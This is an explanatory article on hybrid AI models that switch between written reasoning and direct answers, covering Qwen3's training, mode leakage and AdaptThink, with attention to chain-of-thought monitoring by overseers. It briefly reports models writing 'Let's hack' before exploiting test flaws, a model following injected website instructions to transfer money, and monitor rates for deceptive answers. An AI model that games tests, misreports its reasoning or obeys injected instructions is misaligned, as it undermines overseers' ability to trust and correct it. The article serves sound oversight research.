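# Hybrid AI models that switch between extended thinking and direct answering

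## What a hybrid model is and why its reasoning is read

A hybrid model is a single language model with two ways of answering. In thinking mode it writes out its reasoning, sometimes at great length, before answering, while in direct-answer mode it answers at once. Both modes use the same weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model writes. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and described it in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* as "the first hybrid reasoning model on the market".

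Writing out its reasoning improves a model's answers to hard questions. Developers also read this reasoning, mostly with the help of other models, for signs that the model is cheating or deceiving its user, but a direct answer gives them no reasoning to read.

### Tokens, chains of thought and reasoning models

Language models read and write text in tokens. Amazon, which sells access to Claude, defines a token as the smallest unit of text a model can process, such as a word, a phrase or a single character. A model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it, including those it has just written.

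A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. Since later tokens depend on earlier ones, the model can write down an intermediate result and build on it, as a person does with scratch paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a form of working memory. For some years users got chains of thought by asking an ordinary chat model to think step by step. A reasoning model, by contrast, is explicitly trained to write an extended chain of thought before it answers or acts.

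Most of that training is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model makes many attempts, the program scores the final answers, and training adjusts the weights so that the text leading to correct answers becomes more likely. In the simplest version, nobody grades the reasoning itself, so it affects the score only through the final answer.

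The gains were large from the start. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, reports that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, OpenAI's chat model at the time, solved 12 percent.

The table below shows the two modes answering the question "What is the probability of getting at least one six when rolling three dice?" The thinking-mode column condenses an example from Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the safety document that came with the model. The direct-answer column is invented to illustrate the format.

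| Part of the output | Thinking mode | Direct-answer mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking block | Find the probability of no sixes, then subtract from 1. One die misses with probability 5/6, so three dice miss with probability (5/6)³ = 125/216 ≈ 0.5787. At least one six: 1 − 125/216 = 91/216 ≈ 0.4213. | Empty or absent |
| Visible answer | The probability is about 42.13%, with a three-step explanation of the calculation. | The probability is about 42%. |

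The thinking block is the marked-off part of the output that holds the chain of thought. When Alibaba's Qwen3 models answer directly, they write an empty block, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Current Claude models leave the block out in that case.

A direct answer can still contain an explanation. In Anthropic's example, the visible answer gives the figure first and then the steps. Because a model writes from left to right, steps that follow a figure cannot have helped produce it. The explanation is correct here, but someone with only the visible answer would be reading an account written after the result.

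### Why direct answers exist

Even if thinking improves answers, a developer may turn it off to save money. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in either mode, and counted thinking tokens as output. Thinking tokens can make up most of the bill. In a sample response in *Steering thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, 312 of the 348 output tokens were thinking tokens. The output would have cost about a tenth as much if the model had given the same answer directly.

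Extended thinking also makes users wait longer. Tom's Guide, in *Anthropic just launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with new 'hybrid reasoning model'*, reported a demonstration in which the extended response took 52 seconds, longer than the quick response, though the reporter found it a lot more useful. The wait is reasonable for a hard problem, but most people would take the quick answer when translating a sentence or looking up a capital city.

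Training can also lead a model to reason less. A developer may add a length penalty, which lowers the model's reward as its chain of thought grows. If the model gets a question right with or without thinking, the shorter response earns the higher reward, so over many rounds the model tends to drop reasoning where this doesn't reduce accuracy. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) identifies limits on reasoning length as an incentive for models to reason less.

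Cost is one of several reasons models may put less of their reasoning into writing. Some researchers are building models that reason in internal strings of numbers that are never turned into words, and Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into text. Ordinary models may also write out less of their reasoning as they grow, because a larger model does more computation for each token and so, as OpenAI points out, has more opportunity to work things out internally. Direct-answer mode, unlike these, is a deliberate product feature already in wide use.

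### From separate models to one

In 2024, thinking and direct answering came in separate products. OpenAI released o1 in September of that year and offered it alongside GPT-4o. In OpenAI's blind comparisons, people preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. Users who wanted the better answer for each task had to know when to switch models.

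Claude 3.7 Sonnet put both modes into one model. Anthropic argued that reasoning should be an integrated capability rather than a separate model, just as people use a single brain for quick responses and deep reflection. Qwen3 followed in April 2025 with downloadable weights. The Qwen Team gave a more practical reason, which was to reduce the cost and complexity of running separate models for the two kinds of task.

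In July 2025 the Qwen team went back to separate thinking and non-thinking models, a reversal that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded in *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507* as the releases came out. The team judged that holding both modes in one set of weights reduced quality. Nebius (2025), a cloud provider, quotes the team as saying "we decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode" in order to "get the best quality possible". The analysis firm SemiAnalysis describes the later Qwen3.5 as again combining both modes in one model, and FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 Highlights* describes its successor the same way, with thinking on by default and an option to turn it off.

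In August 2025, OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5, a system of two main models, one fast and one that reasons, with a router that picked one for each request. Under the definition used here, GPT-5 was a routed system rather than a hybrid model, though ChatGPT users would have had trouble telling the difference. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) announced OpenAI's plan to merge the capabilities into a single model.

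### Why developers read the chain of thought

A chain-of-thought monitor is a person or a second model that reads the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. It is usually a model, because there is too much text for people to read. The monitor flags suspicious cases, and the developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case to a person for review.

When OpenAI launched o1, the first commercial reasoning model, it already suggested that it might one day monitor the chain of thought for signs that the model was manipulating the user. For this to work, OpenAI said, the model must be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users. Partly for that reason, OpenAI showed users only a summary.

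The condition explains why a chain of thought can reveal things that an answer does not. Developers train answers to look helpful and harmless, but reinforcement learning on checkable results puts no such direct pressure on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues argue that the reasoning may therefore contain information that training penalises in the answer, including an intent to misbehave. Models have written "Let's hack" and similar things before exploiting a flaw in a test. One wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to, a sign of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

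This is also why an explanation in a visible answer is a poor substitute for a thinking block. Even if the explanation comes before the conclusion, it is in the part of the output that the developer has trained to make a good impression.

For the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI tested this method on a large set of conversations representative of real use. A monitor looked for answers that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. It flagged about 4.8 percent of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, and about 2.1 percent from a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model. These rates are estimates, since on an internal test set 81 percent of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84 percent of the deceptive cases. The rates also mix minor lapses with serious ones, but they let OpenAI check whether its training against deception had worked outside the laboratory. OpenAI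 added that models without a readable chain of thought may have similar problems, but that these are much harder to study.

By April 2026, OpenAI routinely monitored chains of thought in its frontier reasoning models and in agents it uses internally. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report this in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* and call the method a practical safeguard today. Nobody in this literature treats it as a complete safeguard. A chain of thought can omit what drove a decision, and researchers disagree about how far overseers should rely on it.

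### What is left to read

When a model answers directly, the overseer has an action-only monitor, which has access to inputs, answers and tool calls (the commands a model sends to other software) but no chain of thought. In the money transfer case, such a monitor would have the website's text and the transfer itself, and a careful reader might connect them, but it would lack the sentence in which the model gave its reason. OpenAI found that monitoring actions and outputs alone works far less well than monitoring the chain of thought, and that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor.

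Even if models skip reasoning only on easy requests, its absence can matter, because an easy decision can have large consequences. Approving a payment or deleting a directory takes one short command, which a model may be able to issue without reasoning first. Korbak and colleagues concede that not all dangerous actions will require reasoning to execute, especially as people routinely trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks.

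Models can also do more and more without writing anything down. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, measures no-CoT capability, or how hard a task a model can complete with no chain of thought, by task length. It finds that this length has doubled roughly every year. This raises the questions of what overseers can still learn about a consequential decision when the model did not think in writing, and what could make up for the missing reasoning.

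### Who chooses the mode

Part of the answer depends on mode selection, the decision about which mode handles a request. A user, a developer, a router, or the model itself can make this decision.

Anthropic let users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn thinking mode on or off, and developers could also set a thinking budget, which capped the length of the chain of thought in tokens. Qwen3 let users switch modes with a short flag in the message. An organisation that controls such a switch knows in advance which of its requests will produce no reasoning, and it can keep thinking on for the ones it cares about.

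A router usually chooses between extended thinking and direct answering for the user. GPT-5's router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as an instruction to think hard. OpenAI kept training it on signals such as how often users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. None of these signals directly measures how much damage a wrong or dishonest answer could do.

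In adaptive thinking, the model decides for each request whether to think before answering. Anthropic describes its current Claude models as weighing the complexity of the input, and one conversation can contain turns with a thinking block and turns without. Users and developers can influence the decision through the effort level, which makes the model more or less inclined to think. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, people using the Claude app can no longer turn thinking off on several recent models. Even with thinking on, the model may skip it for simple requests at lower effort levels. Because the model being overseen makes this choice, an overseer may learn only from the finished response whether there is any reasoning to read.

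## How one model is trained to hold both modes

A mode switch works only if the model has been trained to respond to it. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes how the Qwen team trained Qwen3 to do this, and researchers later used the downloadable weights to check how well the two modes separate.

Qwen3 acquired its two modes in post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that, pre-training on about 36 trillion tokens had taught it to predict the next token. Post-training had four stages for Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights, and for the flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion and uses 22 billion of them for each token. The stages were a cold start on long reasoning, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, thinking mode fusion, and general reinforcement learning. Both models learned to think before answering first, and learned to answer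 without thinking later.

### Learning to reason

In the cold start, the model learns to imitate examples of long reasoning. The team collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of tests. To keep only problems that call for reasoning rather than a good guess, it dropped any that an older chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, could solve without a chain of thought. An earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem, and human annotators assessed the cases where it kept failing.

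The team removed solutions that reached a wrong answer, repeated themselves heavily, looked like guesswork, or contained reasoning inconsistent with the summary after it. The last filter is useful for oversight because a chain of thought that doesn't match the answer would mislead anyone reading it, although later training could still make the two inconsistent. The team kept the cold start short to establish a pattern of reasoning and leave most of the improvement to the next stage.

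That stage used only 3,995 problems, each with an automatic way to check the answer. The team chose problems that were new to the model and as hard as possible, but still within its reach. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, give the formula for scoring an attempt:

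advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so useful problems are those the model solves only some of the time.

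The flagship model's score on AIME'24, a 2024 US mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1 percent over 170 steps of this training.

### Adding direct answers

Thinking mode fusion added the second mode through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. For the thinking examples, the team gave the cold-start problems to the model that had just finished reinforcement learning and kept only its good responses. They trained the model on its own responses to preserve its reasoning ability.

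The direct examples covered a much wider range of tasks, including coding, mathematics, creative writing, role-playing and question answering. The team included extra translation tasks to help with languages that have little training text, and used automatically generated checklists to assess response quality.

Each direct-answer example included the flag /no_think, and most thinking examples included /think. The flag could appear in the user's message or in the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions. The table below shows how the template formats one query in each mode. The query and responses are invented, and italic descriptions replace the template's special markers.

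| Position | Thinking mode | Direct-answer mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *marker that opens the user's message* | *same marker* |
| 2 | What is 17 × 24? /think | What is 17 × 24? /no_think |
| 3 | *markers that close the message and open the response* | *same markers* |
| 4 | *marker that opens the thinking block* | *same marker* |
| 5 | 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so the total is 408. | *nothing* |
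| 6 | *marker that closes the thinking block* | *same marker* |
| 7 | The answer is 408. | The answer is 408. |
| 8 | *marker that closes the response* | *same marker* |

The team kept an empty thinking block in direct answers so that both modes would share one format. The block also gives developers a more reliable way to turn off thinking than the flag. When a developer changes the enable_thinking setting, the software writes the empty block at the start of the response, and the model continues with the thinking phase already over. With the flag alone, the model has to produce the empty block itself, so the result depends on how well it has learned the rule. Neither method stops the model from reasoning in the visible answer.

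The team taught the model to think by default by including some thinking examples with no flag. It also built longer conversations with flags scattered at random through the user's messages, in which the correct response always obeyed the last flag. This rule is convenient for users, but a developer who puts /think in the system message can't count on getting a chain of thought, because a later /no_think from the user overrides it.

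### Cutting a thought short

Fusion also made thinking budgets possible. When the chain of thought reaches the user's limit, the software stops it and inserts a sentence written as if by the model. The sentence mentions the user's limited time and continues, "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now." The software then closes the thinking block, and the model answers from the reasoning it has completed.

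The team reports that Qwen3's ability to answer from interrupted reasoning emerged from fusion, without training on interrupted reasoning. Fusion had taught the model to answer both after a full chain of thought and after none, and an interrupted chain lies between the two. On four benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science, the flagship model's scores rose smoothly as the thinking budget increased.

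A thinking budget saves money, but it can leave a chain-of-thought monitor with an incomplete record. If the software stops the model's thinking while it is still comparing two options, the record will contain the comparison but may not contain the reason for the final choice.

### What the last stage changed

General reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, from following instructions to using tools. Some rewards came from fixed rules, some from a model that compared responses with a reference answer, and some from a reward model trained on human preferences. The team also rewarded the model for following the mode flags and for keeping its thinking inside the markers.

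The team built a test called ThinkFollow to measure switching, using conversations with randomly placed flags. Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 after fusion and 98.9 after general reinforcement learning. In thinking mode, its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 73.0 before fusion to 85.0 at the end of training.

On the hardest reasoning tasks, however, the model's thinking-mode scores fell. Its AIME'24 score dropped from 83.8 before fusion to 81.4 at the end of training, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, dropped from 68.4 to 65.7. The team suspected that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the loss in exchange for versatility. These figures don't show how much of the loss came from adding a second mode, because the same two stages also taught the model many other things.

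The flagship's scores by mode, from 2025, show how much the written reasoning contributed:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Thinking mode | Direct-answer mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | Competition mathematics | 85.7 | 40.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming problems | 70.7 | 35.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.1 | 62.9 |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | 92.7 | 89.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83.4 | 83.2 |
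| Arena-Hard | Open-ended requests | 95.6 | 96.1 |

Thinking roughly doubled the scores in competition mathematics and programming, though the team also gave the model a looser prompt for programming in thinking mode. It made almost no difference to the scores for following instructions and answering open-ended requests. Based on these scores, a developer who mostly handled such requests would have had little reason to pay for thinking, but the scores don't cover differences in safety between the modes.

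### Passing both modes to smaller models

The six smaller Qwen3 models acquired both modes through distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. This replaced the four training stages. The students first trained on responses the teachers had generated in each mode, which taught them basic reasoning and how to switch between modes.

Each student then generated its own responses, in one mode or the other, while a teacher supplied its probabilities for the next token at every position. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between them. One common form adds up p × log(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. Suppose that, after a /no_think flag and the marker that opens the thinking block, the teacher gives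 a 90 percent probability to closing the block immediately and the student gives 50 percent. If everything else is treated as a single alternative, the divergence is about 0.37. It falls to zero when the student matches the teacher, so the student can learn to switch modes without a separate reward for doing so.

Distillation also took less processor time than reinforcement learning. The team compared this second phase with reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, starting both from the same student model with 8 billion weights. Distillation raised the AIME'24 score from 55.0 to 74.4 in 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning raised it to 67.6 in 17,920 hours.

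Some forms of distillation can blur the modes, however. Adhinarta and colleagues examined a method in which a single model serves as both teacher and student. The student answers with thinking off, while the teacher has thinking on and can also read a reference solution. In theory, the teacher helps the student learn from that solution. They found that the solution barely changed the teacher's probabilities, and that most of the effect in mathematics came from passing on thinking-mode behaviour. The method could therefore raise direct-answer scores just by making direct answers more like thinking.

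### Why Qwen split the modes and later rejoined them

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* presents fusion as a success. But the team abandoned it within months, after discussions with the community, according to a post on X that VentureBeat quoted.

Junyang Lin, a former leader of the Qwen team, writes in the essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* that the main difficulty in merging the two modes was the training data. Good direct answers are short, quick and correctly formatted, while good thinking explores alternatives and spends more tokens on hard problems. Without careful data selection, a merged model tends to be mediocre at both: its thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, and its direct answers become less reliable and cost more than customers want to pay. Lin admits that the team "did not get everything right" in balancing the merger against the quality and variety of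 its data.

The other reason was that many customers ran large batches of routine work, such as labelling or rewriting text, and wanted a cheap model that followed instructions. Merging the modes offered them no obvious benefit, and separate models let the team work on each set of problems independently. Lin's account is credible as an insider's explanation, but Lin gives no measurements. The small losses in mathematics and coding during Qwen3's training are consistent with the account, though they are hardly large enough to explain the decision alone.

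Lin still considers a unified model the right idea, provided it offers a smooth range of effort and ideally sets the amount of thinking itself. The 3.7 series continues Qwen's return to combined models. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for hybrid models that handle both images and text, tests that series in both modes.

The default mode differs even within one model series. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.5 Highlights* describes thinking as the default for Qwen3.5, but the smaller model in DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5 2B* answers directly unless a developer turns thinking on. An organisation that switches to the smaller model to save money could lose its chains of thought without anyone deciding to turn thinking off.

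Developers have gained more control over the switch between thinking and direct answering. They can turn thinking off through the enable_thinking setting, according to documentation from the hosting company Parasail. The lighter Qwen3.5 models lack the switch that users could previously type into a message, according to a user guide, *How to Disable Thinking Output in Qwen3.5 Models Using LM Studio*. If the guide is right, users of those models can no longer override a developer's choice by typing /no_think.

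### How other developers combined the modes

Other Chinese developers were adopting hybrid models while Qwen was moving away from them. Lin's essay mentions GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which both offer thinking and non-thinking modes. In a blog post comparing ways to fuse the modes, Cho (2025) interprets DeepSeek's design as an attempt to keep the two kinds of output separate within a single model.

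The Korean company SK Telecom had a similar problem with its first large hybrid, described in the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). The model was trained on 4.6 million reasoning examples and 2.9 million direct ones, and its developers had to work to stop it from confusing the two modes. According to the company's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), this happens because reasoning examples are much longer, so they can dominate training and lead the model to think even when the user has asked for a direct answer.

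One remedy is to limit the amount of reasoning data. SK Telecom cites another model whose developers used 1.5 reasoning tokens for every direct one. For A.X K2, the company accepted a ratio of about 13 to 1 but changed the examples, pairing a thinking response with a direct response to the same prompt. If all the mathematics examples include thinking and none of the casual conversations do, a model can learn to choose its mode by topic and ignore the switch. When the prompts are identical, only the switch indicates which response to give.

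The pairing was incomplete, since the final dataset had 6.7 million reasoning examples and 2.4 million direct ones. The company then used the two modes about equally often in reinforcement learning. It reports that the model switches between them reliably and says it tracked mode confusion throughout post-training.

### Reasoning that leaks into direct answers

Mode leakage occurs when a model switched to direct answering leaves its thinking block empty but still reasons at length in the visible answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* by comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older chat model with no thinking mode, on MATH500 (a set of 500 mathematics problems), AIME24 and GPQA. They measured the length of the answers and counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which reasoning models often write when they reconsider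 a step.

| Measure | MATH500 | AIME24 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 703 | 1,729 | 775 |
| Average tokens, Qwen3-8B answering directly | 958 | 4,062 | 1,365 |
| Average tokens, Qwen3-8B thinking | 4,384 | 11,395 | 7,451 |
| Reflection words, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflection words, Qwen3-8B answering directly | 646 | 184 | 616 |
| Reflection words, Qwen3-8B thinking | 83,703 | 12,184 | 66,152 |

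The word counts are totals over all responses. Qwen3-8B clearly responded to the switch. On MATH500, it wrote about 130 times as many reflection words when thinking as when answering directly. But its direct answers were longer than the older model's on all three benchmarks, and more than twice as long on AIME24. In one example, the model left its thinking block empty, worked through a geometry problem in the answer, wrote "Wait", said its result was incorrect and then gave another wrong one.

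Reflection words identify only some of this reasoning, so the researchers also used a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to judge the responses. It found reasoning in 92 to 100 percent of the direct answers from three sizes of Qwen3. This result is less serious than it sounds, because the geometry question included an instruction to reason step by step. If the other questions did too, the models were following instructions when they showed their working. The judge's published results also cover only Qwen3, so they don't show how often it would have found reasoning in an ordinary chat model's worked solutions.

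A controlled comparison gives better evidence that training on thinking causes the leakage. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of a Qwen2.5 model on 80,000 examples each: one on only thinking examples, one on only direct answers, and one on a mixture. On MATH500, the direct-only version averaged 430 tokens and wrote no reflection words, while the mixed version in direct-answer mode averaged 2,971 tokens and wrote 64,622 reflection words. The mixed version also solved 77 percent of the problems, compared with 53 percent for the direct-only version, so the extra text probably helped. The effect was much weaker on AIME24, where the mixed version wrote only one reflection word and averaged 854 tokens, compared with 583 for the direct-only version.

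### Training the leakage away

The researchers then varied the training to find out what makes direct answers more direct. Four factors mattered:

- **More data.** With 140,000 examples, direct answers on MATH500 shrank to 776 tokens, not far above the 609 of the original chat model. Accuracy in direct-answer mode stayed fairly stable.
- **Different questions for each mode.** Direct answers were shorter when the thinking and direct examples came from different questions, with almost no change in accuracy.
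- **A larger share of direct answers.** The models learned to think easily but needed more examples to learn to be brief.
- **Thinking first, then both modes.** With 20,000 examples, this order cut direct answers on MATH500 from 2,214 tokens to 870, compared with mixing everything from the start.

The last result supports the order Qwen chose. The researchers suggest that the long reasoning examples otherwise keep the model from learning when to be brief, though they haven't tested this explanation directly.

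Wang and colleagues' finding about different questions may be compatible with SK Telecom's use of pairs, because SK Telecom wanted the model to obey the switch, while Wang and colleagues measured how brief it was after obeying. Wang and colleagues also went back to pairs for their final recipe, because using each question twice gave them more examples, and the larger dataset helped more than avoiding pairs did.

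That recipe combined 140,000 examples with the two-phase order. Compared with an ordinary mixture of 80,000 examples, it reduced the length of direct answers on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 and the number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy stayed at about 63 percent.

On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, direct answers shrank from 2,014 tokens to 957, but accuracy dropped from 81.0 to 60.6 percent, below the original chat model's 66.3 percent. The paper's general statement that the recipe maintains accuracy doesn't hold for this benchmark. Much of the leaked reasoning was apparently helping the model find the right answer.

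### Giving each mode its own layers

If the two modes interfere because they share weights, another solution is to have them share fewer. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives every layer two feed-forward parts, one for thinking and one for direct answers, and leaves the rest of the model shared.

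The last flag in the prompt determines whether the model uses its thinking or direct-answer feed-forward parts for the entire response. During training, each example changes the shared weights and only the feed-forward parts for its own mode. The finished model has about 1.67 times as many weights as an ordinary one but does no more computation per token, because only one set of feed-forward parts is active at a time.

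For training, the researchers used 27,000 thinking examples and 27,000 direct answers written by Qwen3's flagship model. They kept only direct answers that were correct, reasonably short and free of reflection words. Their baseline was the same 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model trained with their earlier recipe. On AIME24, the split model's direct answers averaged 4,101 tokens, compared with 8,665 for the baseline, and 0.35 reflection words, compared with 6.01. Accuracy in direct-answer mode rose from 35.3 to 44.7 percent, and thinking mode did about as well as before.

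Answers can therefore become both shorter and more accurate, which the MMLU-STEM result had put in doubt. Still, an answer of 4,101 tokens runs to several pages and is direct only in that its thinking block is empty. The results also varied between models. In a version built on Qwen2.5-7B, reflection words such as "wait" disappeared from the answers to GPQA questions, yet those answers grew from 2,910 to 3,857 tokens.

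Some leakage came from the starting model. The researchers found the least in the version built on the old chat model and the most in the one built on the hybrid Qwen3-4B. They suspect the shared attention weights retain reasoning patterns from earlier training. Training on harder problems with longer chains of thought also increased leakage, though it improved accuracy for the stronger starting model.

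Even Qwen's separate models don't fully keep extended reasoning apart from direct answering. Wang and colleagues started from the 4-billion-weight Instruct model, which is officially non-thinking. On AIME24 it averaged 9,932 tokens per answer and solved 63 percent of the problems, a score close to those of the hybrid models in thinking mode. It had no thinking block, so all of its reasoning was in the answer.

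### Leakage as something to read

Leakage is a defect for a developer trying to cut costs, but it has some value for an overseer because an action-only monitor can read everything in the visible answer. If a model works through a decision there, the monitor may find a mistaken assumption or a suspicious motive that a one-line answer would have hidden. The loss of accuracy on MMLU-STEM suggests that the model uses at least some leaked text to reach its answer, which makes that text more informative than an explanation written afterwards.

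Leakage is still a poor replacement for a thinking block, since preference rewards, like those in Qwen3's last stage, shape what a model writes in its visible answer. It is also unreliable, as it was heavy on some benchmarks and nearly absent on others. These experiments measured it on exam questions, where showing the working is normal, rather than on short commands to other software.

Even so, training a model to give cleaner direct answers may remove some of the only reasoning that an action-only monitor can read. Neither study by Wang and colleagues tested a monitor, so the size of that loss is unknown. Researchers could measure it by running the same monitor on a model's direct answers before and after such training.

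## How a model learns to choose its own mode

The Qwen team taught Qwen3 to follow a mode flag, so a person or a program still had to set it. A model that chooses for itself needs further training to make direct answers more likely on some queries than on others. In May 2025, four research groups published methods for this, all of which use reinforcement learning and give the model less reward when it thinks needlessly.

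### How AdaptThink rewards direct answers

In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) started with reasoning models that thought before every answer. They made such a model answer directly by forcing its first token to be the marker that closes the thinking block. In a pilot study, a 7-billion-parameter model answered each MATH500 problem 16 times in each mode. On the three easiest of the five difficulty levels, it was about as accurate without thinking as with it. On the four easiest levels, thinking raised the success rate for fewer than half of the problems.

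Because the first token alone decides the mode, the model can learn to choose by changing how likely it is to write that token. The researchers wanted as many direct answers as possible without letting average accuracy fall below that of a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. To train towards this goal, they turned the accuracy requirement into a penalty with weight λ and divided everything by λ. This leaves a bonus for direct answers, δ = 1/λ. Training then maximises the average of this quantity over queries and responses:

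δ × D(y) + R(x, y) − R_ref(x)

Here x is the query and y is the response. D(y) is 1 if the response's first token closes the thinking block and 0 otherwise. R(x, y) is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. R_ref(x) is the reference model's average score on x, which the researchers estimated from 16 attempts before training.

For a single response, this quantity is the advantage, which works as it does in GRPO. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the reference model solves a problem 80 percent of the time. A correct answer has an advantage of 0.25 if it is direct and 0.20 if it follows thinking. A wrong answer has −0.75 if it is direct and −0.80 if it follows thinking. Correctness affects the advantage of any one response far more than the mode does, but the small bonus for answering directly adds up over thousands of responses.

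The original model almost never closes its thinking block immediately, so ordinary sampling would produce few, if any, direct answers to reward. The researchers therefore set the first token themselves during training. For each problem, half of the responses began by closing the block, and the other half began with a word such as "Alright" that leads into thinking. The training formula corrects for the difference between these fixed probabilities and the model's own. Both modes stay in the sample throughout training, so the model can return to one it has come to use rarely.

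### When a direct answer pays

Averaging the advantage over many attempts gives a break-even rule. Training makes direct answering more likely on a query only if both of these hold:

chance of being right directly + δ > chance of being right with thinking

chance of being right directly + δ > the reference model's chance of being right

At the start of training, the thinking model and the reference model are the same, so the two conditions are equivalent. The table applies the rule to three invented queries, on the assumption that the reference model does as well as the thinking mode. Here δ = 0.05, the value the researchers used for their main results.

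| Query | Right directly | Right directly + δ | Right with thinking | Average advantage of answering directly | Favoured mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | +0.02 | Direct |
| Hard | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.93 | −0.28 | Thinking |
| Beyond the model | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 | Direct |

On the easy query, training favours the direct answer even though it is wrong slightly more often than the answer reached by thinking. δ limits how much accuracy the model can lose by skipping thinking, here to five correct answers in a hundred.

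The rule favours direct answers both when a problem is simple enough, as Zhang and colleagues describe, and when it is too hard for the model to solve even with thinking, as the third row shows. The model receives the bonus whether or not the direct answer is correct, so it gets a higher reward by answering directly when thinking won't help. The choice of mode therefore depends on how much thinking improves the model's chances, which is only partly a matter of how easy the query is.

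### What AdaptThink saved

The researchers trained two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen on 40,000 mathematics problems. They tested both on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH500 and AIME 2024.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Tokens before | Tokens after | Answered directly after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, GSM8K | 79.0 | 83.1 | 978 | 480 | 86.9 |
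| 1.5 billion weights, MATH500 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 4,887 | 1,782 | 76.8 |
| 1.5 billion weights, AIME 2024 | 29.4 | 31.0 | 12,073 | 6,679 | 40.4 |
| 7 billion weights, GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 682 | 309 | 99.6 |
| 7 billion weights, MATH500 | 90.2 | 92.0 | 3,674 | 1,875 | 76.6 |
| 7 billion weights, AIME 2024 | 53.5 | 55.6 | 10,306 | 8,599 | 6.3 |

On average, the smaller model's responses became 53 percent shorter and the larger model's 40 percent shorter, while accuracy rose by 2.4 and 2.3 points. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems usually makes a model better at mathematics, so the choice of mode probably doesn't explain the gain in accuracy. When the researchers set δ to zero, the smaller model's accuracy rose by 5.5 points, more than with any bonus.

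A fairer comparison for the token savings is a method tested on the same problems in the same study, which penalises length but always keeps thinking on. It improved the smaller model's accuracy by 2.0 points and shortened its responses by only 25 percent. Letting the model skip thinking therefore roughly doubled the saving.

In practice, the method does not enforce the accuracy requirement that motivated it, because the researchers chose δ by hand. With δ at 0.1, the smaller model's average accuracy fell to half a point below its starting level, and it answered 83.5 percent of the AIME problems directly, compared with 0.2 percent with no bonus. The AIME problems are the hardest in the test, and the model solves fewer than a third of them even with thinking. Many of its direct answers to them may be the quick failures in the third row of the earlier table.

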